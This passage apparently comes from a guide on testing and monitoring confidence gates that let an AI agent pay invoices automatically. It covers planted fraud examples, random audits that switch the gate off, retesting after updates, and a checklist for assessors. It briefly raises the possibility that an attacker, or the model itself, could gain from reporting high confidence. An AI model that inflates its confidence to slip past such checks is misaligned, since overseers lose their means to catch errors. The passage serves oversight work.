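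The main argument against relying on the number is the sample size required, because the most serious failures are usually the rarest. Developers can partly answer this by planting errors. Suppose the danger is an invoice with a fraudster's bank details, and about 1 in 1,000 invoices are like this. If the gate stops all 300 planted examples, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The risk that an invoice is fraudulent and gets through is then below about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with ordinary invoices would take about 300,000 test cases. But the planted examples have to resemble real fraud, and the company has to know how common this fraud is. The method also works only for failures that somebody has thought of.

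A further objection is that general-purpose models have no complete list of uses. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that conditions in open environments also change over time, and that handing control to a person is often impossible, for example when a car has to brake faster than a driver could react. A general-purpose assistant has no natural boundary on its uses, but the company can avoid much of this problem by limiting the gate to known suppliers and formats and sending everything else to a clerk, regardless of the agent's confidence.

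A model may be confident for the same reason that it is wrong. An agent that misreads a 1 as a 7 in an amount has no reason to doubt the result. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that confidence measures learned by the model itself can contribute, but consider them unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because of such common causes. A second language model may misread the same digit. Comparing the amount with the original purchase order is a better check because it uses different information.

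### Monitoring and updates

The gate sends clerks only the payments with low confidence, so an error with high confidence may go unnoticed until a supplier complains. The company therefore also has to check a random sample of automatic payments.

A moderate sample can catch a large change in the error rate. Suppose a clerk checks 200 automatic payments each week, and the company switches the gate off if two or more are wrong. If the error rate were 1.6%, as it was after the purchase of the foreign business, the company would have about an 83% chance of switching the gate off in the first week. If the error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false alarm would be about 2% a week. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take much longer to notice.

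Old test results may no longer count after a model update. Bloomfield and colleagues say that tests supporting a reliability claim must use the version of the software that the claim covers, and that results from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably cannot replace them. A new prompt or tool can change an agent's behaviour too. The company can save time by running the new version on stored invoices with known answers, provided nobody used them to train or tune it. It also has to add recent invoices, or the test set will gradually stop resembling the invoices the agent handles.

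### A checklist for assessors

Kaur's reporting template for safety tests asks for the number of cases and failures, what counts as one case, and how strongly cases are correlated. An assessor could ask the developer of a confidence gate similar questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What does the claim count? | A definition of a wrong accepted output, the error limit and the confidence level |
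| How did the developer choose the threshold? | Selection data that are separate from the test data |
| Is the test large enough? | The number of accepted cases and errors, an upper bound on the error rate, and an adjustment for similar cases |
| Do the test cases match the intended use? | A comparison with recent real inputs, and separate error rates for important types |
| What happens to unfamiliar inputs? | Fixed limits on what the gate may accept, and tests with new kinds of input |
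| Does the confidence number add anything? | A comparison with simple signals such as the number of steps |
| How much useful work does the gate accept? | The share of correct outputs that pass |
| Do the other safeguards miss the same errors? | Results from running them on the gate's own misses |
| Can the gate stop rare, severe failures? | Tests with planted errors, and limits on the damage one output can do |
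| Could an attacker or the model gain from a high number? | Tests with hostile inputs, and a description of what training rewarded |
| Who would notice if the gate got worse? | Regular random checks of accepted outputs, and an error count that switches the gate off |
| Does the evidence apply to the current version? | A new test after each change to the model, prompt or tools |
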